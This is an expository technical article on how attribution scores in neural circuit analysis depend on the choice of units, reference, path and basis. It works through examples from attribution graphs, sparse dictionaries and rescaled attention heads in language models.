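# Basis dependence of attribution scores in neural circuit analysis

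## What do attribution scores in a neural circuit measure?

An attribution score is the share of a change in a neural network's output that is credited to one internal part of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, compute many of these scores to find *circuits*, small subnetworks that account for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. Most of the networks they study are transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

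### Activations, units and bases

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at each layer, by an *activation vector*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The *residual stream* is the running total of these vectors at one token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token, and every layer adds to it:

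r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here a(i) is the output of layer i's attention block and m(i) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block is made up of *attention heads*, which carry information from one token position to another. Each head computes an attention pattern (how much weight each position gets) and applies a fixed linear map to the information it carries. The MLP works on one position at a time. In its simplest form, it multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. An *MLP neuron* is one entry of the vector between the two matrices. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

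Because the residual stream is a sum, any component can directly affect any later one. Researchers can therefore draw the whole model as a graph, with components as nodes and routes through the stream as edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour.

Researchers choose what counts as a node. A *unit* is whatever receives a score, whether a whole attention head, a neuron, or a direction in activation space. A *basis* is a set of directions that gives every activation vector a unique list of coordinates, one per direction. For example, the same vector has coordinates (3, 1) along the usual axes and (2√2, −√2) along axes rotated 45 degrees counterclockwise.

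Some bases have a better claim on our attention than others. In a *privileged basis*, the architecture itself singles out the directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the standard example: the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each hidden entry separately, so those entries are special, whereas the entries of the MLP's output vector are not. (The word "neuron" blurs this. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use it for a coordinate of any activation vector, with or without a nonlinearity in front of it.)

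Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and spreads each concept over many of them. Hence the interest in a *dictionary*, a learned set of directions, usually more numerous than the dimensions, of which only a few are in use at any moment. A *sparse autoencoder* learns one by writing each activation vector x as

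x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where the v's are the dictionary's directions ("features"), the f's say how active each feature is, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Marks and colleagues gave their autoencoders 64 times as many directions as the vector had dimensions, and ε still held between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance. With that many directions there are endlessly many ways to write the same x, and it is training, which rewards sparsity, that settles on one. A *transcoder* is a close relative. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through sparse features, so it stands in for a computation and not just for a vector. (Whether learned features beat plain neurons as units is a live dispute.)

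### Three ways to score a unit

In a grammatical example from Marks and colleagues, the actual prompt is "The teacher" and the reference prompt is "The teachers". The metric m is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". An attribution score measures how much one unit inside the model contributes to the difference in m between the two prompts.

The most direct answer is the *effect of replacing the activation*. Run the model on the actual prompt x, overwrite the unit's activation a with its value a′ from the reference prompt, let the rest of the computation proceed, and see how far the metric moves:

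replacement effect = m(x) − m(x, with a set to a′)

(Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign.) This procedure, activation patching, intervenes directly on the model, but it requires one run of the model per unit. The five models that Li and Subramani studied have two to four billion parameters and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each.

*Attribution patching* was the first popular shortcut. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating the model as locally linear and multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to a tiny change in the unit:

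attribution patching score = (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every unit at once. Nanda estimated that this is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for scoring each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the shortcut to edges. Averaged over three tasks, it recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a slower automated search that uses activation patching to decide which edges to prune. But it approximated activation patching poorly. On a Python docstring completion task, its scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, later reported a correlation of just 0.006 with the true effects for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. Nanda had warned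 that the method works well for small activations such as head outputs but badly for whole residual streams, and that it should be used to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the failure with a one-variable network. Its output f(x) rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and stays flat at 1 afterwards. When x moves from 0 to 2, the output changes by 1. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times change gives a score of 0. If the gradient is taken at x = 0 instead, the score is 2, twice the true effect. Both conventions are in use. Nanda takes the gradient in the reference run, and Marks and colleagues take it in the actual run.

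Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients* as the remedy. Go from the reference to the actual state in a straight line, average the gradient along the way, and only then multiply by the change. For unit i in a list of units a:

IGᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂aᵢ, taken at a′ + α(a − a′), dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½ and the score is ½ × 2 = 1, which is correct. More generally, the scores of all the units sum to the total change in the metric. Sundararajan and colleagues used this *adding-up* property as one of several axioms to justify the rule. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), *integrated gradients* remains the most widely used rule of its family. Marks and colleagues approximate it with ten steps per unit.

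In a circuit, a unit's integrated gradients score can depend on whether the units move together or alone. For example, the output m = a + b − ab is 1 if either unit is 1 and 0 if both are 0. Both units are 1 in the actual state and 0 in the reference. Replacing a alone leaves m at 1 because b is still 1, so the replacement effect of a is 0, and the same is true of b. If both units move together along the straight line, integrated gradients gives each unit ½, which adds up to the full change of 1. If a moves alone with b held at 1, its score is 0, because for a single number the integral of the gradient equals the replacement effect. Arora and colleagues define integrated gradients for one unit moving alone. "Integrated gradients" in a circuit paper can therefore mean two different quantities, a better estimate of the replacement effect or a division of a joint effect.

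### Building an attribution graph

The scores so far describe a unit's effect on the final output. An *attribution graph* also includes scores for each unit's effect on later units, for one prompt at a time. Most current work follows the construction in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic.

The method first replaces the model's MLPs with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To correct this, the method adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and token position, as a constant vector called an *error node*. The copy then matches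 the original exactly, but only on the prompt used to compute the error nodes.

Two sources of nonlinearity between features remain. One is the attention patterns. The other is normalisation, the step in which the model divides a vector by its overall size before a block uses it. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at the values they had on the prompt. Every direct route from one feature to a later one is now a linear map, and the edge weight follows:

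A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is the *virtual weight*, the amount by which the target's input rises per unit of source activation. The direction that s adds to the residual stream travels to t along every route of residual connections and frozen heads. The virtual weight is the dot product of the resulting vector at t with t's encoder vector, the direction to which t responds. It excludes routes through other features because these appear in the graph as two or more separate edges.

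It follows that the incoming edges of a feature sum to its *preactivation*, the number that must clear a threshold for the feature to become active. The preactivation hₜ is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the residual stream at t's layer and position. In the frozen model that stream is a sum of vectors, one for each token embedding, each active earlier feature and each error node. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, and each of those is one edge:

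hₜ = Σₛ A(s→t)

The preactivation is the sum of the contributions from the sources and error nodes, plus a constant where the model or the transcoder has bias terms. Each source contributes its activation times its virtual weight. In a made-up example without bias terms, a source with activation 4 and virtual weight 0.5 contributes 2.0, another with activation 3 and virtual weight −0.2 contributes −0.6, and an error node contributes 0.1, so the preactivation is 1.5.

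Inside this frozen model, the three scores from the previous section are equal for any direct edge. Switching the source off lowers hₜ by aₛ · w(s→t). Gradient times change gives the same number, and so does the average gradient along any path, because the gradient is constant. Ameisen and colleagues present this as a main advantage of the design, which makes attribution "a well-defined, principled operation". That seems right, but attribution is well defined here because they fixed the nonlinearities, and the comparison is still with a source activation of zero.

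Because the attention patterns are fixed, an edge can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the head moved it. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier token "Sally" but doesn't show why the head attended to that token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. To do so, they switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and lost the exact linearity through the MLPs.

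Error nodes also limit what an attribution graph can explain. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backward stops at any error node it reaches. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and nobody could trace what had led the model to refuse.

Researchers have still applied the method to more models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built such graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends them to a model that takes images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends them to image generators.

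### Reading a claim off a graph

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word feed features that promote its first letter in the right position. These feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole, which raise the logit for "DAG". They therefore claim that the model extracts the initial of each word and assembles the acronym from these initials.

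Getting from the edge weights to that sentence takes several steps. The raw graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. After pruning, the incoming edges no longer sum to the preactivation. The researchers then group features by hand. For example, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but the diagram shows them as one box because only the initial D matters here.

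They also tested the claim in the original model by setting all the features in a box to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing a word's features suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened those for "DA". This is decent evidence for the paths in the diagram, but not evidence about attention, because the attention patterns stayed fixed during the interventions too. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, but the researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. So its near-zero score does not mean that the word is unimportant to the model.

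### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

High scores identify candidate units. To test whether those units account for the behaviour, researchers use ablation, overwriting activations with something uninformative, often their average over a dataset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set an example for later work in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They used a circuit of 26 attention heads to explain how the language model GPT-2 small picks the recipient in sentences like "John gave the bag to…", and judged the circuit by faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

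*Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit C and compute

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M is the full model and ∅ the model with every unit ablated. The ideal is 1. Circuits small enough to read can fall far short. One that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand, for verb agreement across a relative clause, had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

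*Circuit completeness* concerns how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated. The usual measure applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. The ideal score is 0, which means that the rest of the model cannot produce the behaviour without the circuit.

Confusingly, "completeness" is also the usual machine-learning name for the adding-up axiom, and Arora and colleagues use the word in both senses in one paper. The two properties are independent. Go back to m = a + b − ab, with zero as the ablated value. Integrated gradients gives each unit ½, and the scores add up perfectly. Now propose the circuit that consists of a alone. Its faithfulness is 1, since a suffices. But ablate a and b still produces the full output, so the completeness measure is also 1, the worst possible value. Adding-up is a fact about how a rule divides a total, and circuit completeness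 a fact about what the rest of the network can do unaided. (Ameisen and colleagues' "completeness score" is a third thing again: roughly, the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and not from error nodes.)

### Units, reference and path

Every score above depends on three choices, and none of them is forced by the model's behaviour.

The choice of units can change the conclusion. Li and Subramani traced circuits for six tasks in five models, first using whole attention heads and MLP blocks as units, then single MLP neurons. With the large units, a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit consisted of units that recurred in at least half of the task's examples. With neurons, the median was 3.9 per cent. However, ablating a task's neuron circuit hurt that task much more than ablating another task's neuron circuit did, whereas with the large units the two ablations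 had almost the same effect. So the claim that a model reuses the same components on every example holds for the large units but not for neurons. This comparison changes the size of the units; changing their directions at a fixed size is a subtler matter.

The *reference* determines what attribution scores explain. Nanda points out that comparing two prompts that differ only in who gives the bag to whom cannot reveal how the model knows that a name should come next, because that part of the computation is the same in both runs and cancels. The units involved in it can receive large scores when their activations are compared with zero instead, as Marks and colleagues do when they have no second prompt.

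The *path* is the route from the reference to the actual state. In the two-unit example, a straight line gives each unit ½, but switching on a first and then b gives a the full score and b zero. Scores in real models similarly depend on the rule used. Li and Subramani scored the same units on the same pairs of prompts with two current rules. The first averages gradients along a straight line. The second, the RelP method of Jafari and colleagues, replaces the gradient with coefficients from a partly frozen model. The rank correlation between the two rules' scores averaged 0.36. For large units, the two rules' circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the first rule's circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

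The scores are still meaningful. Each correctly measures a precisely defined quantity in the network, and interventions like those on the acronym prompt can support an explanation based on it. But a published circuit is usually presented as a claim about the model, with no mention of units, reference or path. This leaves open which of those claims would still hold if the researchers had chosen differently.

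## What changes when the same activations are written in another basis?

A change of basis changes which directions are the units, but each unit is still one direction, and the network, prompt and activation vector stay the same. This is a smaller change than going from attention heads to neurons, which changes the size of the units. The simplest case is a linear effect measured against a reference of zero, such as a direct edge in an attribution graph. The path from the reference to the activation doesn't affect the scores in this case, so any disagreement between two sets of scores comes from the basis.

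### One effect in three bases

Suppose an activation vector is h = (3, 1) and a later unit applies weights g = (1, 2) to it. The total effect is the dot product g · h = 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. In the standard basis, each coordinate's score is its value times its weight, so the scores are 3 and 2.

If we rotate the axes 45 degrees counterclockwise, the new directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and the coordinates of h become 2√2 and −√2. The weights change too, because a unit step along the first new direction raises the output by g · (1, 1)/√2 = 3/√2, and a unit step along the second raises it by 1/√2. The scores are now 6 and −1.

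In a third basis, the first direction points along h and the second is at right angles to it. The second coordinate of h is then 0, so the first direction gets the full 5.

| Basis | Coordinates of h | Weights | Scores | Total | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual axes | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Rotated 45 degrees | 2√2, −√2 | 3/√2, 1/√2 | 6, −1 | 5 | 7 |
| Aligned with h | √10, 0 | 5/√10, 5/√10 | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 |

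The total score is the same in all three bases, but most of the conclusions a reader would draw from the individual scores change. In the first basis, two units contribute fairly evenly to the total. In the second, one unit's score is larger than the total and the other's is negative. In the third, a single unit accounts for the entire total.

The general formula shows why. Put the new directions into a matrix B as its columns. The coordinates of h become B⁻¹h and the weights become Bᵀg, so

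scoreᵢ = (B⁻¹h)ᵢ · (Bᵀg)ᵢ

Summing over i gives gᵀBB⁻¹h = g · h, and B drops out. In a single term it generally doesn't, unless B only reorders the directions or changes their lengths. (Doubling a direction's length halves the coordinate and doubles the weight. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) makes the same distinction for some scores on weights: they survive reciprocal rescaling but not general mixing.)

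Researchers can do all this inside a real network without retraining it by inserting a layer that converts the activations to the new coordinates, followed by a layer that converts them back. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) uses this method to score frequencies instead of moments in time. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) uses it to score directions inside image classifiers. The 2022 paper also shows that gradient times activation has the form above, with the gradient in place of g, and that integrated gradients from a zero reference has the same form, with the averaged gradient. The same arithmetic therefore applies to the rules in circuit papers, although the path also matters when effects are nonlinear.

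### How far the scores can move

If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the score of a direction u is (u · h)(u · g). As u turns, this number ranges between

½(g · h − |g||h|) and ½(g · h + |g||h|)

which in the example is from −1.04 to 6.04. The lower limit is negative unless g and h point in exactly the same direction. Chormai and colleagues prove the corresponding guarantee: if the gradient is a positive multiple of the activation, no basis of this kind produces a negative score. In every other case, some basis contains a unit that appears to inhibit the output. "The circuit contains an inhibitory unit" is therefore a weak claim until someone defends the basis.

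Chormai and colleagues use this freedom to search for the direction with the highest average score over a set of images. They then trace that direction's score back to patches of the image, delete the patches from the highest-scoring down, and record how fast the output falls. On one version of the classifier VGG16, the area under the curve was 5.36, where lower is better. It was 9.28 for a random direction, 7.92 for the direction that captures most of the activations' size, and 5.97 for the whole activation vector. The chosen direction's high score doesn't show that it is more useful, since they selected for it. But the search didn't optimise for the patch test, so that result suggests that some bases are more useful than others.

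Because the sum of absolute scores changes with the basis, pruning can keep different units in different bases. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight, divide by the sum of absolute weights into the same target, and by default keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output. A simple version of this rule, applied to the example, keeps the smallest set of units with at least 80 per cent of the summed absolute scores. In the usual basis the shares are 60 and 40 per cent, so both units stay. In the rotated basis the first unit has 86 per cent, so it is the only one kept, with a score of 6 even though the total effect is 5.

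The rotation can also lower the share of units it leaves unchanged. Suppose that a third source, at right angles to the other two, adds 1 to the same target. Its share is 1/6 in the first basis and 1/8 in the second, because the contributions of the other two now partly cancel. A pruning threshold could fall between these values, in which case the third source would be kept in the first basis and pruned in the second.

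Every activation vector has an aligned basis, so a researcher can get a perfect circuit of one unit for any single prompt. But in the basis built for (3, 1), a second prompt with activation (1, 1) gets scores of 2 and 1, so the circuit needs both units. A small number of active units is only informative if the basis stays fixed over many prompts.

*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) comes close to treating a property of its test signals as evidence about the network. Kechris and colleagues built a small network by hand to tell slow waves (around 1 cycle per second) from fast ones (around 4). Integrated gradients over points in time gave high scores at regular intervals, which explained little. Over frequencies, it gave the whole score to the one frequency in the signal, which matched the filters they had built in. But each test signal was a pure wave. With a zero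 reference, every absent frequency scores zero whatever the network does with it. Because the scores must add up to the difference in output between the signal and the reference, the frequency that is present gets the entire score. The better argument for frequencies is that the network's filters pass or block them, and the paper derives a formula that links the scores to the filters' strength.

### A direction has no score of its own

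When the directions are at right angles to each other, the score of a direction u, (u · h)(u · g), depends only on u, h and g. But dictionary features outnumber the dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles, and a feature's score then also depends on which other features are in the dictionary.

Go back to the usual axes. Keep (1, 0) and replace its companion (0, 1) by (1, 1). Now

h = 2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (1, 1)

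The weights are g · (1, 0) = 1 and g · (1, 1) = 3, so the scores are 2 and 3. The score of (1, 0) has fallen from 3 to 2, although the direction, the activation and the readout are the same as before. It fell because the other basis vector now accounts for part of h that (1, 0) accounted for before. If the other basis vector is (k, 1), the score of (1, 0) is 3 − k, which can be any number.

A direction's score also depends on whether it is a writing direction or a reading direction. The examples above treat (1, 0) as a writing direction, meaning that the activation is a sum of multiples of such vectors, as in a sparse autoencoder's decoder. A concept vector from a linear classifier is a reading direction, and its coordinate is the dot product with h. Chormai and colleagues give a formula for reading directions in which each weight comes from a row of the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of concept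 vectors, and every row depends on all the vectors. For the reading directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the coordinates of h are 3 and 4, the weights are −1 and 2, and the scores are −3 and 8. The score of (1, 0) is therefore 3, 2 or −3, depending on the other direction in the basis and on whether the two are writing or reading directions.

Requiring directions to be at right angles solves the problem only if there is some independent reason to trust the original coordinates, because whether two directions are at right angles depends on the coordinates used to measure the angle. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplies hidden activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse. This changes the angles between activations but not the network's output. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, it changed the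 cosine similarity between pairs of activations by 0.13 on average, while the predictions stayed the same. The overlap between an activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What ablating one coordinate holds constant

Ablation changes the model's state instead of just dividing up a sum, but for a linear effect its results depend on the basis in the same way. Setting a coordinate to zero lowers the output by exactly that coordinate's score.

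In the standard basis, ablating the coordinate of (1, 0) changes h from (3, 1) to (0, 1), and the output drops from 5 to 2. If the second basis vector is (1, 1) instead, ablating the coordinate of (1, 0) changes h to (1, 1), and the output drops only to 3. Both edits move h along (1, 0), but by different amounts. If (1, 0) and (1, 1) are instead used as reading directions, where each reading is a dot product with h, the edit must set the first reading to 0 and keep the second at 4. This changes h to (0, 4), and the output rises to 8.

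*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines concept erasure in this last way. The method replaces the original vector with the closest vector whose dot product with the erased concept is zero and whose dot products with all the other concepts on the list are unchanged. Adding a concept to the list can therefore change the edit that erases another.

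*LEACE* (2023), a method for removing a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can recover it, contains an example of the same choice. Let x₁ and a label z each be 1 or −1 at random, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. All the information about z is in x₂, and it can be erased by setting x₂ either to 0 or to x₁. Both edits remove the component along (0, 1), but the other basis vector is (1, 0) for the first edit and (1, 1) for the second. The average squared size of the edit is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second is preferable if the aim is to change the activations as little as possible.

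But the measured importance of z depends on which edit is used. For the earlier data point (1, 2) and readout (1, 2), the output is 5. The first edit lowers it by 4 and the second by 2, because the first also removes the part of x₂ that repeats x₁. The ablation results don't establish whether that part should count towards the concept.

### Edge weights in another dictionary

An edge in an attribution graph has a basis at both ends. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes all the virtual weights between the features of two dictionaries, one at an earlier layer and one at a later layer, as a single matrix:

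W = E J D

The columns of D are the directions that the earlier features write. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. The rows of E are the directions that the later features read. The entry in row j and column i is the virtual weight from source i to target j, which still has to be multiplied by the activation of i to give the edge weight. (Li uses the ordinary Jacobian of one block of the model, whereas Ameisen and colleagues freeze the nonlinearities first. The algebra is the same.)

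Now take two pairs of dictionaries, A and B, for the same two layers. Suppose that each writing direction in A is a combination of writing directions in B, with the coefficients in the columns of a matrix M, so that D_A = D_B M. Suppose likewise that each reading direction in A is a combination of those in B, with coefficients in the rows of N, so that E_A = N E_B. A's virtual weights are the product of E_A, J and D_A. After both substitutions this product has five factors, and the middle three multiply to B's virtual weights, so

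W_A = N W_B M

The dictionaries may have different numbers of features, since M and N needn't be square. Each virtual weight in A is a weighted sum of virtual weights in B, possibly all of them.

Extend the example to two targets. In B, the sources write (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first target has weights 1 and 2, as before, and the second has weights 1 and 0. In A, the sources write (1, 0) and (1, 1), the first target reads the difference between B's two targets, and the second target is the same as in B. Then

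W_B = [1 2; 1 0], M = [1 1; 0 1], N = [1 −1; 0 1], W_A = [0 2; 1 1]

with a semicolon between rows. In B there is no edge from the second source to the second target. In A that edge exists, and the missing one runs from the first source to the first target. Which edges are absent is often the most interesting thing about a circuit diagram, and it depends on both dictionaries.

The virtual weight from the first source to the second target is 1 in both dictionaries, because both contain the same writing and reading directions for that pair. The edge weight still changes, because the first source has activation 3 in B and 2 in A. The second target's incoming edge weights are 3 and 0 in B, and 2 and 1 in A.

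The rule is exact, and some M and N always exist if B's directions span the whole activation space, as a large dictionary's normally will. But M and N may be dense, in which case one edge in A corresponds to small contributions from nearly every edge in B. The translation is readable only if M and N are sparse, which the algebra doesn't guarantee.

Published graphs also show only active features, which can break the rule. Li proves that the graph of A's active features follows from the graph of B's active features if the relevant entries of M and N put no weight on features inactive in B. Otherwise, part of A's graph comes from edges that B's graph leaves out, and this part is large in Li's measurements on retrained dictionaries.

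### What stays the same

For linear effects, several quantities survive:

- **The total effect.** For a fixed target, this is the sum of all incoming edges, error nodes and constant terms included. Two dictionaries that reconstruct an activation with different errors will generally credit their features with different sums.
- **The effect of a fully specified edit.** Replacing h by a particular vector h′ changes the output by g · (h′ − h), and no basis appears in that expression. "Set h to (1, 1)" is such an edit. "Ablate (1, 0)" isn't one until the companions are known.
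- **The virtual weight between a fixed writing direction and a fixed reading direction.** The rank of the whole matrix W, roughly the number of independent channels between the two layers, also stays the same as long as each dictionary spans its space.
- **The summed score of a block of directions, when only the basis inside the block changes.** Chormai and colleagues write it as (Uₖᵀh) · (Uₖᵀg) for a block Uₖ of perpendicular directions, and rotating the directions within the block leaves it unchanged.

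The condition on blocks also restricts how directions outside the block can change. If we add a third coordinate to the example, so that h = (3, 1, 2) and g = (1, 2, 1), the first two directions have a summed score of 5 and the third scores 2. Rotating the first two by 45 degrees changes their scores to 6 and −1, which still sum to 5. If we instead keep the original first two directions and replace the third, (0, 0, 1), with (1, 0, 1), the three scores become 1, 2 and 4. The total is still 7, but the block's summed score has fallen from 5 to 3.

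Similar features can be grouped into one box, as Ameisen and colleagues did with their three features for "Digital". The box's summed edge weight to a given target stays the same if another dictionary differs only in how it divides the space spanned by those three features. If the dictionary also differs outside the box, the sum can change.

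## Can two networks that compute the same function receive different scores?

A *reparameterization* changes a network's weights without changing its output for any input. In the previous section, the weights stayed the same and only the description of the activations changed. Some measures of importance rank a network's parts in completely different orders before and after a reparameterization. Most circuit scores don't, but there are exceptions inside attention heads.

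### Rescaling an attention head

To decide how much weight to give an earlier token, an attention head computes a *query* vector from the activation at the current position and a *key* vector from the activation at the earlier one. With these activations written as rows x and y, the query is xW_Q, the key is yW_K, and the attention score is their dot product:

score = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

An attention head's query and key weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, affect its output only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. If we multiply W_Q by a number c and W_K by 1/c, the product stays the same, and so does the head's output.

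The gradients do change. Suppose a head has a single query weight of 2 and a single key weight of 3, and the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) rises by 1 for each unit of their product. The gradient is 3 for the query weight and 2 for the key weight. With c = 10, the weights become 20 and 0.3, the product is still 6, and the gradients become 0.3 and 20. The length of the combined gradient rises from 3.6 to 20.

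More generally, if a network uses two matrices only through their product BA, then for any invertible matrix G

B′ = BG, A′ = G⁻¹A

gives the same product. For queries and keys, B is W_Q and A is W_Kᵀ. Rescaling is the case where G is c times the identity matrix. Other choices of G mix the coordinates of the query with each other and make the opposite change to the key. The same freedom exists between a head's value matrix, which picks out the information to copy, and its output matrix, which writes that information to the residual stream.

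In the original form of attention, only these rewrites and reordering the heads preserve the function, except at a negligible set of special weights. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, extend this result to rotary position encodings, which many current models use. These encodings rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation sits between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so G has to commute with it and can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), this reduces the query-key freedom in a head with D dimensions from D² numbers to D, or from 16,384 to 128 when D is 128. Rotary encodings don't reduce the value-output freedom.

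These freedoms involve a small share of a model's parameters. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counts 1.3 per cent of them as redundant in GPT-2 and 0.3 per cent in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Accounting for LLaMA's rotary encodings, which Van Nierop omits, lowers the second figure to about 0.2 per cent. Engineers still use these freedoms. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing models at low precision, learns rotations of the value vectors that suppress outliers. Weight gradients computed after such a step would differ from those computed before it, even if the step itself left the function unchanged.

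### Any ranking is possible

In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim proves that rescaling can rank heads in any order without changing the function. The result holds for any number of heads that can be rescaled independently, when each head is scored by the length of its combined gradient for A and B and neither gradient is zero for any head.

The proof is short. If a and b are the squared lengths of the gradients for A and B before rescaling, the score S after rescaling B by c and A by 1/c satisfies

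S(c)² = ac² + b/c²

In the example, a = 4 and b = 9, so S² is 13 at c = 1 and about 400 at c = 10. The expression has a minimum of 2√(ab) and grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small. A head can therefore have any score from its minimum upward. To produce a given ranking, choose a number above every head's minimum, assign the heads increasing targets above that number in the order you want, and solve for each head's c. (In models where several heads share the same keys, those heads must also share c, so the theorem applies to groups of heads.)

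Kim applied this construction to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Scales between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of the 12 heads in one layer. No prediction changed, and the logits moved by less than 0.00001.

### Tests on trained models

The theorem concerns adversarially chosen scales. Kim also ran 66 audits with a fixed set of scales on DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA models trained for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Each audit rescaled the heads of one layer, checked that the predictions were the same, and compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after. The median overlap was one head out of three, the same as for two random choices of three heads from the 12 in each layer.

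Those scales were deliberately strong, from 0.125 to 10. In separate tests on DistilBERT, the average overlap was 0.51 for that range and 0.79 for scales between 0.5 and 2. The problem also appeared outside these text classifiers. The median overlap was again 1/3 for an image classifier and for the medium and large versions of GPT-2, and it was 1/2 for TinyLlama, a small model with rotary encodings and shared keys.

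In one test, Kim removed the 22 of ELECTRA's 144 heads with the smallest gradients, once using the original weights and once using the rescaled ones. The two lists shared 18 heads. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.18 per cent to 50.92 per cent, about the level of guessing, with the list from the original weights, but only to 94.84 per cent with the list from the rescaled weights. Pruning with the original list removed every head in the last layer, while pruning with the other left two of them. The trained weights produced the worse ranking here, which is a reason not to treat them as the correct version and rescaling as a corruption of it. But this was the largest gap in 14 such tests. With scales between 0.5 and 2, RoBERTa's gap was 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task and below one point on film reviews.

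Ordinary models are much closer to balanced than the networks in any of these tests. For eight public models, Kim calculated the scale that would make the two matrices in each pair equal in size. It was always between 0.837 and 1.077. Three epochs of fine-tuning left the balance in DistilBERT almost unchanged. The audits therefore don't show how much balancing an ordinary model's weights would change its ranking, though they do show that networks with identical behaviour can have very different rankings.

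### Should a score depend on the implementation?

Sundararajan and colleagues had already proposed an axiom for attributions to a network's inputs, *implementation invariance*, which requires two networks with equal outputs for all inputs to receive identical attributions. They reasoned that a network often has more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so training can reach different parameter settings that compute the same function, depending on the initialization, and the attributions should not depend on which setting it reaches.

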